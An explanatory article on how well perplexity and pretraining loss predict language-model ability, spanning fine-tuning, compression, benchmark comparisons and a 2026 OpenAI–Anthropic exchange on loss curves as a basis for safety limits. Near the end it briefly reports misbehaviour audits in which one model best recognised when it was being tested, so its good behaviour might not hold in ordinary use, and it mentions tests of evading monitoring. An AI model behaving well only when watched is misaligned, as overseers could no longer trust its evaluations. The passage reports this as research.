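| Films | 24.6; 57.1% | 28.8; 56.7% | 40.9; 51.0% | 71.0; 51.3% |
| Social media | 19.8; 61.8% | 22.3; 58.4% | 30.4; 51.2% | 44.5; 50.9% |
| Takeaway food | 16.4; 67.8% | 19.7; 69.7% | 23.3; 53.2% | 36.1; 48.5% |
| Online shopping | 14.1; 73.1% | 16.9; 67.5% | 18.5; 55.7% | 28.6; 50.5% |

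Lu and his co-authors point to the first column, where accuracy rises from 57.1 to 73.1 per cent as perplexity falls from 24.6 to about 14 (13.7 in their text, 14.07 in their table). The column is weak evidence about prompts because the phrase is the same in all four rows and only the reviews differ. Shopping reviews may be easier to classify than film reviews. The rows are a fairer test because they compare phrases on the same reviews. In three of the four rows, the phrase with the lowest perplexity was the most accurate.

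In a larger test, Lu's team compared the template with the lowest perplexity against a randomly chosen one on eight data sets, using BERT and RoBERTa. The lowest-perplexity template did better in 15 of 16 cases with handwritten templates and in 11 of 16 with automatically generated ones. With RoBERTa and handwritten templates, the average gain was 9.3 points. NSP-BERT, an earlier method that uses labelled examples to choose its templates, was still more accurate on all eight data sets.

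Both studies kept the model fixed, so they can help a user choose a prompt but not a model.

### Giving every model the same fine-tuning

Comparing different models is harder, because their developers trained them on different text. A model that has seen many questions like those in a benchmark will do well on it without being better in general. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, 2026) tried to remove this advantage by fine-tuning every model on a benchmark's training questions before testing it.

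They fine-tuned 61 models from six families, with between 70 million and 14 billion parameters, on each of 24 benchmarks covering language understanding, common sense, question answering, science, mathematics and medicine, for a total of 1,464 combinations. For each combination, they trained the model for five passes through at most 50,000 examples, at three learning rates, and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions. To save memory, they trained a small set of added parameters and left the original ones unchanged.

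They measured perplexity, as bits per byte, on Wikipedia articles, questions from the Stack Exchange forums and summaries of scientific papers. All the texts dated from 2025, after every model in the study had been released, so none could have trained on them. For the comparison after fine-tuning, they first fine-tuned the models on some of the text from each collection, then measured perplexity on the rest.

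The researchers compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. If there are no ties, (1 + τ) / 2 is the share of model pairs that are in the same order in both rankings.

| Rankings compared | Average τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity and task results, both without fine-tuning | 0.48 | 74% |
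| Perplexity and task results, both after fine-tuning | 0.74 | 87% |
| Perplexity before fine-tuning and task results after it, base models | 0.78 | 89% |
| The same, instruction-tuned models | 0.51 | 76% |
| One benchmark and another, without fine-tuning | 0.52 | 76% |
| One benchmark and another, after fine-tuning | 0.76 | 88% |

Without fine-tuning, perplexity was a mediocre guide to task results, though hardly worse than one benchmark was to another. After fine-tuning, perplexity and the benchmarks were all much better guides. The improvement was largest on benchmarks where perplexity had been a very poor guide. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the correlation (τ) with perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 0.20 to 0.71, and on school mathematics problems it rose from 0.32 to 0.66. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, it rose from 0.78 to 0.88.

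The third row matters most to someone choosing a base model to adapt. It means a developer can measure perplexity once, with no fine-tuning and no labels, and get a ranking close to the one they would get by fine-tuning every model on the task. Perplexity predicted the results of instruction-tuned models much less well. Zhang and colleagues expected this, because instruction tuning usually improves benchmark results while making a model worse at predicting general text. Differences in perplexity between two models can then come from their instruction tuning rather than from how well they would adapt.

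Differences in model size may also explain some of the gap between the third and fourth rows. The 12 GPT-2 and Pythia models, which include the smallest in the study, are all base models. Rankings agree more easily when the models differ greatly in size, since a model with 14 billion parameters beats one with 70 million at nearly everything. Even after fine-tuning, agreement between benchmarks was much lower among models of similar size. It was 0.28 for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which means that two benchmarks put only 64 per cent of pairs in the same order. Zhang's team did not publish the same breakdown for perplexity, but perplexity probably also separates models of different sizes better than models of similar size.

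The perplexity results also leave out the eight Gemma models. The testing library splits long texts into blocks, and Gemma models predict badly when a block lacks the special marker that should open every input. Gemma-7B scored 4.78 bits per byte on Wikipedia, against 1.07 for a Pythia model with about a twentieth as many parameters. An evaluator who missed this measurement error would have ranked a strong model far too low.

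Zhang and colleagues say they measure a model's potential, meaning what it could do after adaptation. Most people use a model as its developer released it, so the 0.48 in the first row is more relevant to them. Some commercial models also cannot be fine-tuned, and many newer benchmarks have no training questions to fine-tune on. Only two of the 24 benchmarks require the model to write its own answer, because the smaller models could not do most tests of that kind. The results therefore cover multiple-choice questions and classification much better than long pieces of writing or code.

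### When more pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

Longer pretraining generally lowers perplexity, but Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that it does not always improve results after fine-tuning. They took copies of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions.

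Before fine-tuning, the copies with more pretraining did better on every task. After fine-tuning, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 per cent lower than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2 per cent lower on the ARC science questions. Overall, it did no better than a copy with half as much pretraining, so the last 1.5 trillion tokens had brought no benefit. The base model's accuracy was as misleading as its perplexity would have been, which counts against judging a model by any score taken before fine-tuning.

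Springer and his co-authors call this catastrophic overtraining and explain it by two trends, which the invented figures below illustrate. As pretraining continues, it lowers log-perplexity by less and less, while a fixed amount of fine-tuning raises it by a growing amount.

| Pretraining tokens | Log-perplexity before fine-tuning | Damage from fine-tuning | Log-perplexity after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
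| 10 billion | 3.20 | 0.05 | 3.25 |
| 20 billion | 3.10 | 0.08 | 3.18 |
| 40 billion | 3.04 | 0.13 | 3.17 |
| 80 billion | 3.01 | 0.20 | 3.21 |

The model with 80 billion tokens is the best before fine-tuning, but the one with 40 billion is the best after it.

Later copies from a single training run have had more pretraining, but they were also saved at a lower learning rate. To rule out the learning rate as the explanation, the researchers trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, ending every run at a learning rate of zero. The U-shaped pattern appeared again, both when they added random noise to the models' parameters and when they fine-tuned the models at a fixed learning rate.

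Developers normally choose a learning rate to suit the task, and lower rates do less damage. Even with the best rate for each of six tasks, pretraining beyond some point worsened perplexity on general web text for four tasks and on the task itself for two. These small-model experiments measured perplexity because accuracy is noisier for weak models. They show that longer pretraining can make a model more fragile, but not how many more questions it would get wrong.

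Springer's team also proved a version of the result for a simple linear network, which learns the strongest features of its data first. Suppose that random noise of size γ hits the network's parameters after pretraining, and that d is the number of inputs. Learning one more feature, of strength σ, then changes the loss by at least

2dγ²σ − σ²

The first term is the extra damage the noise can do once the network has learned the feature, and the second is what the network gains by learning it. When σ falls below 2dγ², the damage exceeds the gain, so further pretraining makes the network worse.

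The evidence from full-size models is narrow. OLMo-2-7B showed no such decline when trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, about 430 per parameter. OLMo-1B had roughly 3,000 per parameter, so larger models might need far more text before the problem appears. Springer and colleagues did not test Llama-3-8B, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 1,900 per parameter.

The finding is compatible with Zhang's results. A loss of 2 or 3 per cent between two copies of one model would hardly affect a ranking of 61 models, some 200 times the size of others. Zhang and colleagues also tested each model on the task they had fine-tuned it for, whereas many of the losses in Springer's study came from the model partly forgetting other tasks.

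### Adding a language

In *BLOOM+1*, Yong, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2022) found a clearer conflict between the two scores when they taught BLOOM models new languages. BLOOM's pretraining covered 46 languages, but not Russian, German or Korean. They adapted versions with 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters to eight new languages, mostly using 100,000 text samples for each. One method, continued pretraining, adjusted all the model's parameters. Another trained only adapters, which are small modules inserted into the network.

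On held-out Russian text, continued pretraining gave lower perplexity than adapters. But in the larger models, it did worse than adapters on two Russian tests, working out what a pronoun refers to and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Among models adapted by the same method, perplexity fell as size increased, although the model with 1.7 billion parameters was less accurate on the pronoun test than the one with 1.1 billion.

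A possible reason is that a model can learn to predict Russian without connecting it to what it already knows. Yong's team tested this by using the models' internal representations to match Russian sentences with English ones. Larger models did this better when trained with adapters, but after continued pretraining the smallest model did best and the larger ones did much worse. The team suggests that a large model has room to handle Russian separately from English. It would then predict Russian words well but make less use of skills learned from English text.

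Further training on plain text can also make a model lose skills that perplexity on that text does not measure. BLOOMZ is a version of BLOOM fine-tuned on many tasks. Before adaptation, the smallest BLOOMZ had a median accuracy across prompts of about 38.5 per cent on German questions with three possible answers. With adapters trained on ordinary German text, it scored as low as 33 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

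Yong and colleagues tested the models without fine-tuning them on the tasks, so their results belong with the direct comparisons in Zhang's study, where perplexity also did poorly. Fine-tuning might have let the models with lower perplexity catch up.

### Compression

Developers can compress a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits (quantization), as in the classifier experiments, or by setting some of its parameters to zero or deleting parts of the network (pruning). Many papers on compression rely on perplexity to show that a model still works well after compression. Perplexity looks well suited to this because the original and compressed versions have the same tokenizer and training data, and differ only in the compression.

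Banaei, Bałazy and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Offline Compression*, found that perplexity works as a first check on compressed models. They replaced parts of BERT with smaller approximations, at compression ratios of 3, 10 and 25, and measured each version's perplexity on masked words. They then fine-tuned the versions to recognise paraphrases and classify film reviews. In most cases, the version with the lowest perplexity before fine-tuning performed best afterwards, as in Zhang's study of base models.

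*Compressing LLMs* (Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues, 2023) found less favourable results for Vicuna, a family of chatbots. Perplexity barely changed until pruning had removed 45 to 60 per cent of the parameters. But on trivia questions, the pruned models stayed within 5 per cent of the original's performance only until about 20 or 25 per cent of the parameters had been removed, and did much worse beyond that. Even storing numbers in 8 bits, a mild form of quantization, lowered trivia results by about 8 to 10 per cent.

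The models mainly lost factual knowledge. When Jaiswal and his co-authors put relevant documents in the prompt, Vicuna-7B stayed within the 5 per cent limit up to about 40 per cent pruning, and Vicuna-13B up to about 50 per cent. Summaries of news stories also held up well, though less so for longer stories. A model can evidently forget facts and still read and write fluently, and because most of any text depends on fluency rather than facts, average perplexity hardly changes. *Beyond Perplexity* (2024) reports a similar pattern in TÜLU-2-13B, another chatbot. After half its parameters were pruned with a method called SparseGPT, 98.2 per cent of the model's answers were still informative, but only 38.9 per cent were truthful, down from 52.0 per cent at 10 per cent pruning.

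In 2023, Banaei's team compared versions of one model to find the best, while Jaiswal's team tested how far they could compress a model before it lost abilities. Perplexity can rank versions correctly without showing at what point compression causes serious losses.

#### Recent results

Perplexity can also rank compressed models in the wrong order. In *Half the Experts, All the Code*, Jha (2026) pruned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each layer of this model contains 256 small networks called experts, and only a few of them process any given token. To make a smaller model for programmers, Jha kept the experts that mattered most for code. The last two columns show the percentage of problems solved on two sets of Python exercises.

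| Experts kept | Perplexity on code | Perplexity on general chat | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.38 | 5.20 | 89.0 | 77.2 |
| 75% | 5.42 | 5.80 | 89.0 | 75.9 |
| 50% | 5.49 | 12.00 | 89.6 | 72.8 |
| 37.5% | 5.89 | 30.99 | 86.0 | 73.3 |
| 25% | 5.45 | 30.92 | 78.7 | 65.9 |

Someone choosing by perplexity on general chat would have rejected the model with half its experts, although it was still a good programmer. Perplexity on code would have led them to choose the model with a quarter of its experts over the one with 37.5 per cent, although the smaller model's success rate was about 7 percentage points lower on both tests. In another case, pruning improved a model's perplexity but lowered the share of problems it solved by 58 percentage points.

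One likely reason is that perplexity scores each token after the correct preceding text, while a model writing a program has to continue from its own output. One bad token early on can ruin the program but barely changes the average score. Jha also found a measurement problem like the one in Zhang's study. The formatting that marks chat turns inflated a Gemma model's perplexity 14-fold over the whole test set.

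How well perplexity predicts accuracy can depend on the task. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) found that ranking compressed models for finance by perplexity on Wikipedia text gave the same order as ranking them by how much they had lost on classification tasks, but not on questions that required working with numbers. In the same study, the quantization method GPTQ gave better perplexity than its rival AWQ but worse results on all the numerical questions. Wanda, a pruning method, preserved much of the model's ability to classify but largely destroyed its numerical ability, a difference that a single perplexity figure cannot show.

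*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tested whether quantized models could still define rare words, using eight models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Perplexity clearly identified the versions that were too damaged to use, but for the others it did not show how many definitions they had lost. Two models with similar changes in perplexity differed twelvefold in the share of definitions they lost. Qwen2.5-7B held up well on definitions even though its perplexity rose by 45 per cent, from 7.71 to 11.16, so no fixed limit on perplexity would have separated good versions from bad ones.

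Some developers allow for this by reporting both scores. *POP* (2026), which proposes a pruning method, reports accuracy on question-answering tasks and uses perplexity as a complementary check on stability. *Enabling On-Device Medical AI Assistants via Input-Driven Saliency Adaptation* (2025) instead used perplexity curves to choose how far to prune two medical models for deployment. It removed 50 per cent of Gemma 7B and 67 per cent of LLaMA3 8B, stopping just before perplexity began to rise sharply. That rule is risky for a medical assistant, because in Jaiswal's results the Vicuna models had lost many of their facts well before perplexity rose.

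## Comparisons of released models

The experiments so far changed a few things at a time and kept the rest fixed. Researchers can also compare released models and check whether those with lower perplexity do better on tasks. This is closer to the choice users face, but released models differ in size, training text, tokenizer and post-training all at once. Perplexity is a good guide to their abilities when they vary widely in how well they predict text, but a poor one when they differ mainly in post-training.

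### HELM

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested 30 prominent models from 12 organisations for *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*. Until then, developers had mostly chosen their own tests. The average model had results for only 17.9 per cent of the project's 16 core tasks, and some well-known models had no test in common. The project raised the average to 96 per cent. Every model received the same prompts with five worked examples, because changing the prompt could move one model's accuracy on one task from 30 to 80 per cent.

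They also measured the models' perplexity on The Pile, a large public collection of text, and plotted task accuracy against it. They concluded that perplexity was a poor predictor of accuracy. Yong and colleagues, who had seen a similar mismatch between perplexity and task performance in Russian with their BLOOM models, cite this finding.

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) reanalysed the results by calculating the correlation between each pair of tests. Results on The Pile had a correlation of 0.36 with MMLU and 0.37 with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while MMLU and GSM8K had a correlation of 0.85 with each other. Based on the squared correlations, The Pile accounts for 13 per cent of the variation in MMLU scores and GSM8K for 72 per cent. The Pile correlated much more strongly with a test of predicting tweets (0.91) and a test of English grammar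 (0.73). Perplexity therefore measured something consistent across these models other than the ability to answer exam questions.

Differences in training probably explain much of the mismatch. Training on The Pile gave GPT-NeoX, one of the 30 models, an advantage in perplexity that had little to do with the tasks. Instruction tuning tends to raise perplexity, as Zhang and colleagues noted, but the most accurate model was OpenAI's instruction-tuned text-davinci-002. Anthropic's instruction-tuned model, with 52 billion parameters, came third, behind a model with more than ten times as many. A comparison that mixes tuned and untuned models could therefore show a mismatch even if perplexity ranked the base models perfectly.

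Liang and colleagues also found that a single perplexity figure can hide large differences in how well a model predicts text by different groups of writers. OPT-175B was the best of the 30 models at predicting tweets, but it needed 2.114 bits per byte for tweets in African American English, 40 per cent more than the 1.506 it needed for tweets in White English.

### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the log-perplexity of the company's base models going back to GPT-3.5. He argues that most modern AI methods use intelligence that comes from training a predictor, or equivalently a compressor, on a very large amount of text, and that progress in prediction is therefore the key to understanding progress in AI as a whole.

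OpenAI measured every model on the same held-out code. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.69), GPT-4 about 0.91 (2.48), and a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics about 0.76 (2.14). The typical probability they gave the correct next token was 37, 40 and 47 per cent, respectively. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity between 0.68 and 0.70 (a perplexity of about 2).

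机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the debate, lists Pachocki's reasons for preferring loss as a measure. Loss summarises broad ability in one number and does not saturate as benchmarks do. It may give early warning of abilities that nobody has yet tested, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage that may bring new risks. Pachocki proposes that companies adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models reached a particular milestone.

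The curve is good evidence that OpenAI's models have become more capable as their loss has fallen over four years. Raschka finds it fascinating that a score for next-token prediction still correlates so well with how people perceive the models' performance in real use. The evidence that a given loss produces a given ability is much weaker. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. OpenAI linked the mathematics to 0.76 after seeing the results, and the figure is based on only one series of models. The curve gives reason to expect a model at 0.70 to be stronger than one at 0.76, but it does not show what that model will be able to do.

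### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan answered on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. He uses loss for research and forecasting and would also keep it as an early warning. He considers it a much better guide to a model's ability than training compute, because better algorithms now account for most of the progress. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including some that were the most capable available at the time.

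Kaplan's main objection is that pretraining loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning. He compares it with a capability index, one number that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, and Anthropic calculates its own version, called AECI. These are the figures for five OpenAI models:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | AECI |
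|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than all three but scores below o1 and o3. A rule that blocked models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

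Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have the same loss on Anthropic's test text, about 0.279, but they score 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on the index.

Anthropic calculates AECI itself, so Epoch AI's public figures are a useful check. They are close, at 142.67 for o1 and 147.06 for o3. Anthropic's and Epoch AI's figures for o3 differ by about 2 points, which is small compared with the gaps in Kaplan's argument.

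#### Gains from reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to good results. This can greatly raise accuracy without improving the base model's predictions. Suppose a base model writes out its working on 10 per cent of mathematics problems and gets 80 per cent of those right. It answers the rest at once and gets 20 per cent of them right, so its overall accuracy is 26 per cent. If reinforcement learning leads it to write out its working on 95 per cent of the problems, its accuracy rises to 77 per cent, although it is no better at either way of answering. Developers measure the base model's perplexity before reinforcement learning, so that figure does not change.

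Real reinforcement learning probably also teaches skills that the base model lacks, but the example fits Raschka's view that pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it.

Pachocki notes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, does not lower its perplexity. Perplexity therefore measures what a model can predict without reasoning first, while o1 and o3 get much of their score by working through a problem before answering. 机器之心 reports a related OpenAI finding, which Kaplan accepts, that models can do more tasks without a chain of thought as their loss falls. Loss may track this ability more closely than it tracks the index, which allows models to reason at length.

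*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss usually sets "a lower bound" on what a model can do, but no upper bound. GPT-4.5 fits this description. With more reinforcement learning it might have scored well above 137, but it already beat GPT-4o, which had a weaker base model and a similar style of post-training. The lower bound assumes competent post-training, since a company could tune a strong base model badly.

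#### Where loss and ability agree

The figures that 机器之心 gives for Anthropic's 2026 models also contain good evidence for loss:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

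The correlation between loss and the index is −0.95, and the two measures order 20 of the 21 pairs of models the same way. The exception is the August internal model, which has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but a slightly lower score. Anthropic made all seven models within about half a year, probably with similar post-training, which may be why loss ranks them so well. The three Sonnets, by contrast, came from a period when the company's post-training was changing quickly and its pretraining loss was not.

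In the OpenAI figures, the correlation between loss and the index depends heavily on the range of models. Among GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5, it is 0.08, so loss is of no use for ranking them. Adding GPT-6.2 Astra changes it to −0.88, because that model has a much lower loss and a much higher score than the other four. The second correlation alone does not reveal that loss puts GPT-4.5 ahead of o3.

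#### Objections to a limit on loss

Kaplan has two further objections to using loss as a limit. He thinks developers could make their loss figures worse without weakening the finished model. He also expects a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier.

Kaplan's evidence on risk comes from four Claude models that went through post-training together. On Anthropic's automated audits, where a lower score means less misbehaviour, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. The models with larger, stronger base models behaved better. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also scored highest for recognising when it was being tested, so its good behaviour may not carry over to ordinary use.

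He would track several things besides loss, including a capability index for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Pachocki's proposal also allows for other measurements, so the two disagree mainly about how much weight to give loss.

### A regression on open-weight models

The OpenAI and Anthropic figures show that models with the same loss can differ in ability, but there are too few of them to estimate how fast ability grows at a fixed loss. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 30 November 2026) estimates this rate from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Ivanov used every reasoning model that had an ECI score and an available base model, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for his machine. The 19 models he used were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and have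 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

Ivanov measured each base model's perplexity on web text, code and a mixture of other material. All the text was newer than the models' training data, and he adjusted the scores for differences between tokenizers. He then fitted the formula

ECI = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

where a, b and c are constants. The formula explained 90 per cent of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.90). If the 19 scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, for example, its typical error would be about 3 points.

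The constant c is the annual gain in ECI for models with the same perplexity. Ivanov estimates it at 6.9 points (95 per cent confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so models of equal perplexity improved 52 per cent as fast (between 35 and 75 per cent). The remaining progress, about 6.4 points a year, was associated with better base models.

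#### A good fit and a steady drift

It may seem odd that the formula fits so well when models with the same perplexity keep getting better. Part of the explanation is that the formula includes the release date, so the R² of 0.90 describes perplexity and date together. Perplexity alone can also fit well despite the drift, as long as the models differ enough in perplexity. Suppose that ECI falls by 100 points for each nat of log-perplexity and rises by 6.9 points a year:

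| Invented model | Log-perplexity | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, older | 1.00 | January 2025 | 130.0 |
| Small, newer | 1.00 | July 2026 | 140.4 |
| Large, older | 0.70 | January 2025 | 160.0 |
| Large, newer | 0.70 | July 2026 | 170.4 |

Perplexity alone explains 89 per cent of the variation in these four scores because the 30-point gap between small and large models is bigger than the 10-point gap between older and newer ones. If the large models had a log-perplexity of 0.95, the gap between small and large models would be 5 points, and perplexity would explain only 19 per cent of the variation.

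Ivanov's models differ in size by more than a factor of one hundred, while Kaplan's examples are leading models with similar losses and different post-training, so the two results are compatible. Perplexity distinguishes a model with 8 billion parameters from one with a trillion very well, but it would mislead someone choosing between the best models of two successive years.

The drift was also much faster in Kaplan's examples. OpenAI gained 22 points with almost no change in loss in the 11 months between GPT-4o (May 2024) and o3 (April 2025), or about 24 points a year. Claude Sonnet gained 10.5 points in the eight months between versions 3.5 and 3.7, or about 16 a year. All of Ivanov's models were already reasoning models, so his estimate leaves out the large step up from ordinary chatbots. According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning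 models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

Ivanov infers that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress, but he is not sure that his result applies to the leading closed models. He also notes that companies might behave differently under a cap, with post-training and longer reasoning as the only ways left to improve. The fit uses only nineteen models. Restricting it to one company's models changed the estimate noticeably, though within the error range. Leaving out one of the largest models could also change the estimate, since a few extreme points strongly influence a fitted line.

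### Code, tokenizers and units

All these comparisons assume that a lower loss means a better base model. Several features of the measurements could weaken that assumption.

#### Scoring on code

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI scores its models on code, and developers have focused more on code in recent training. A model trained on more code will predict code better even if it is no better at anything else. Similarly, Shin and colleagues' news model predicted news well and comments badly. Raschka also thinks some gains in pretraining may come from working out how much code to include in the training data.

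Ivanov's results partly answer this worry. Perplexities on his three text mixtures correlated strongly with one another, and his estimate of the drift hardly changed when he used web text or the miscellaneous mixture instead of code. But he studied open-weight models, and tested whether perplexity on code was related to ability in the same way as perplexity on other text. Neither result shows how much of OpenAI's fall in loss since 2025 came from a change in its training mixture. OpenAI would have to publish the same models' losses on other kinds of text to show that. Perplexities on the individual data sets within Ivanov's mixtures also agreed less closely than those on the mixtures, so a single collection of one company's code is a riskier basis for comparing models than his averages.

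Mowshowitz doubts that the curve is an artefact, but he considers it possible and points out that OpenAI admits its held-out set is small. With so small a set, the 0.002 difference between GPT-4o and o3 could easily be noise, but this does not affect Kaplan's point that the losses are nearly equal. The fall from about 0.90 to 0.761 is so large that sampling error is unlikely to explain it.

#### A change of tokenizer

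GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer, and GPT-4o used a newer one, o200k, with a vocabulary about twice as large. GPT-4o may therefore have a higher loss per token, for the same reason as model B in the earlier tokenizer example. Mowshowitz mentions the concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for the change of tokenizer.

If o200k produced 5 per cent fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.859 on the old tokens. GPT-4o would then be clearly better than GPT-4, which had a loss of about 0.91, instead of almost level with it. Comparing the losses per token would therefore make progress between 2023 and 2024 look too slow. The change of tokenizer would not explain why o1 and o3 scored so much higher than GPT-4o if all three used the same one. Reporting the loss per byte would largely remove the problem.

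#### Losses from different companies

The losses of GPT-6.2 Astra (0.761) and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 (0.237) do not show which model predicts text better. Kaplan notes that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Units alone can account for a difference this large. For tokens that average four bytes, a loss of 0.761 nats per token is 0.19 nats per byte.

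Mowshowitz argues that companies' numbers need not be comparable at first, since the most useful information is how each company's own models change. That is reasonable for tracking one company over time, but a common limit would need either a shared test text or a way to convert one company's figures into another's.

Capability scores are easier to compare between companies, but they also depend on the test conditions. Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones. Part of the 3-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra may therefore come from this difference in configuration.

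### The acceleration in 2026

Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham, all of the AI evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published losses. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before a break in February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. They excluded OpenAI's unreleased model, which had a loss of 0.732, from the fit.

Losses changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Mowshowitz reads this as a sign that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models. From GPT-5.3 onwards, pretraining improved quickly again.

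According to 机器之心, METR found that the capability index did not accelerate as much as the loss, which suggests that loss and ability do not have a fixed relationship. Published scores give a rough idea of the difference. On Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.67 in December 2024 and GPT-5.2 scored 152.03 a year later, a gain of about 9 points. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 on Anthropic's version of the index 11 months after that, a further gain of 24 points. The index therefore rose nearly three times as fast in 2026 as in 2025, while the loss fell seven times as fast. A fall of 0.01 in loss went with a gain of about 4 points in 2025 and less than 2 points in 2026.

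These figures mix two versions of the index, and GPT-5.2's score has an error range of about 8 points, so the ratio is uncertain. The direction is what we would expect if post-training produced much of the gain in 2025, because dividing that gain by a tiny change in loss makes each 0.01 reduction in loss appear to add many points. The index's scale may also contribute. Its units come from a statistical model of benchmark results, and a 10-point gain at 170 need not represent the same improvement as one at 130.

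Anthropic's curve is a partial check on OpenAI's, because Anthropic used different test text. The loss of Anthropic's models fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. From April to November 2026 it fell from 0.250 to 0.225, or 0.043 a year, more than twice as fast. But the November model is internal. Among released models, the loss fell to 0.237, about half as far. Anthropic's data therefore support some acceleration, but much less than OpenAI's.

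Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute. This would help show how much of their recent fall came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. A plot against release dates cannot separate the two, because both may have changed during 2026.

### Cause and effect

A newer model usually has more or better training text, better algorithms, more reinforcement learning and more effective surrounding software than an older one. All of these can raise a capability index, but only some lower the loss. Because companies improved both loss and ability over time, the two would correlate even if most of the gain in ability came from post-training. The correlation of −0.95 among Anthropic's recent models has this weakness, since the models with the lowest losses are also mostly the newest.

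Companies release the models that turn out well, and may abandon a base model with a poor loss before post-training it. They also decide how much reinforcement learning each base model gets. If a company saved its most intensive post-training for its best base models, gains from post-training would look like gains from low loss in a comparison of finished models. If it gave less post-training to a large model that was expensive to run, low loss would look less valuable than it was. This may have happened with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released without the reasoning training it gave o1 and o3.

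The comparison of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 is closer to an experiment because their pretraining loss is almost the same. Something other than a lower loss therefore raised the index by up to 22 points. Reinforcement learning is the most likely explanation, and Epoch AI notes that the faster growth in its index roughly coincides with reasoning models and the increasing focus on reinforcement learning. But o1 and o3 also use more computing for each answer, and their developers may have changed other parts of post-training. The three scores alone are not enough to work out how much each of these causes contributed.

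To measure the effect of loss itself, researchers would have to give base models with different losses the same post-training, as Zhang and colleagues did on a small scale with fine-tuning. Kaplan's four Claude models went through post-training together, but they differ in size, and he used them to compare misbehaviour. A similar test of ability, with several leading base models and several fixed amounts of reinforcement learning, would show whether a lower loss still helps after heavy post-training. It would also show whether the gains from pretraining and reinforcement learning add or multiply. If they multiply, a model with a better base gains more from reinforcement learning, and a forecast that simply adds Ivanov's 6.9 points a year would be too low for the strongest models.

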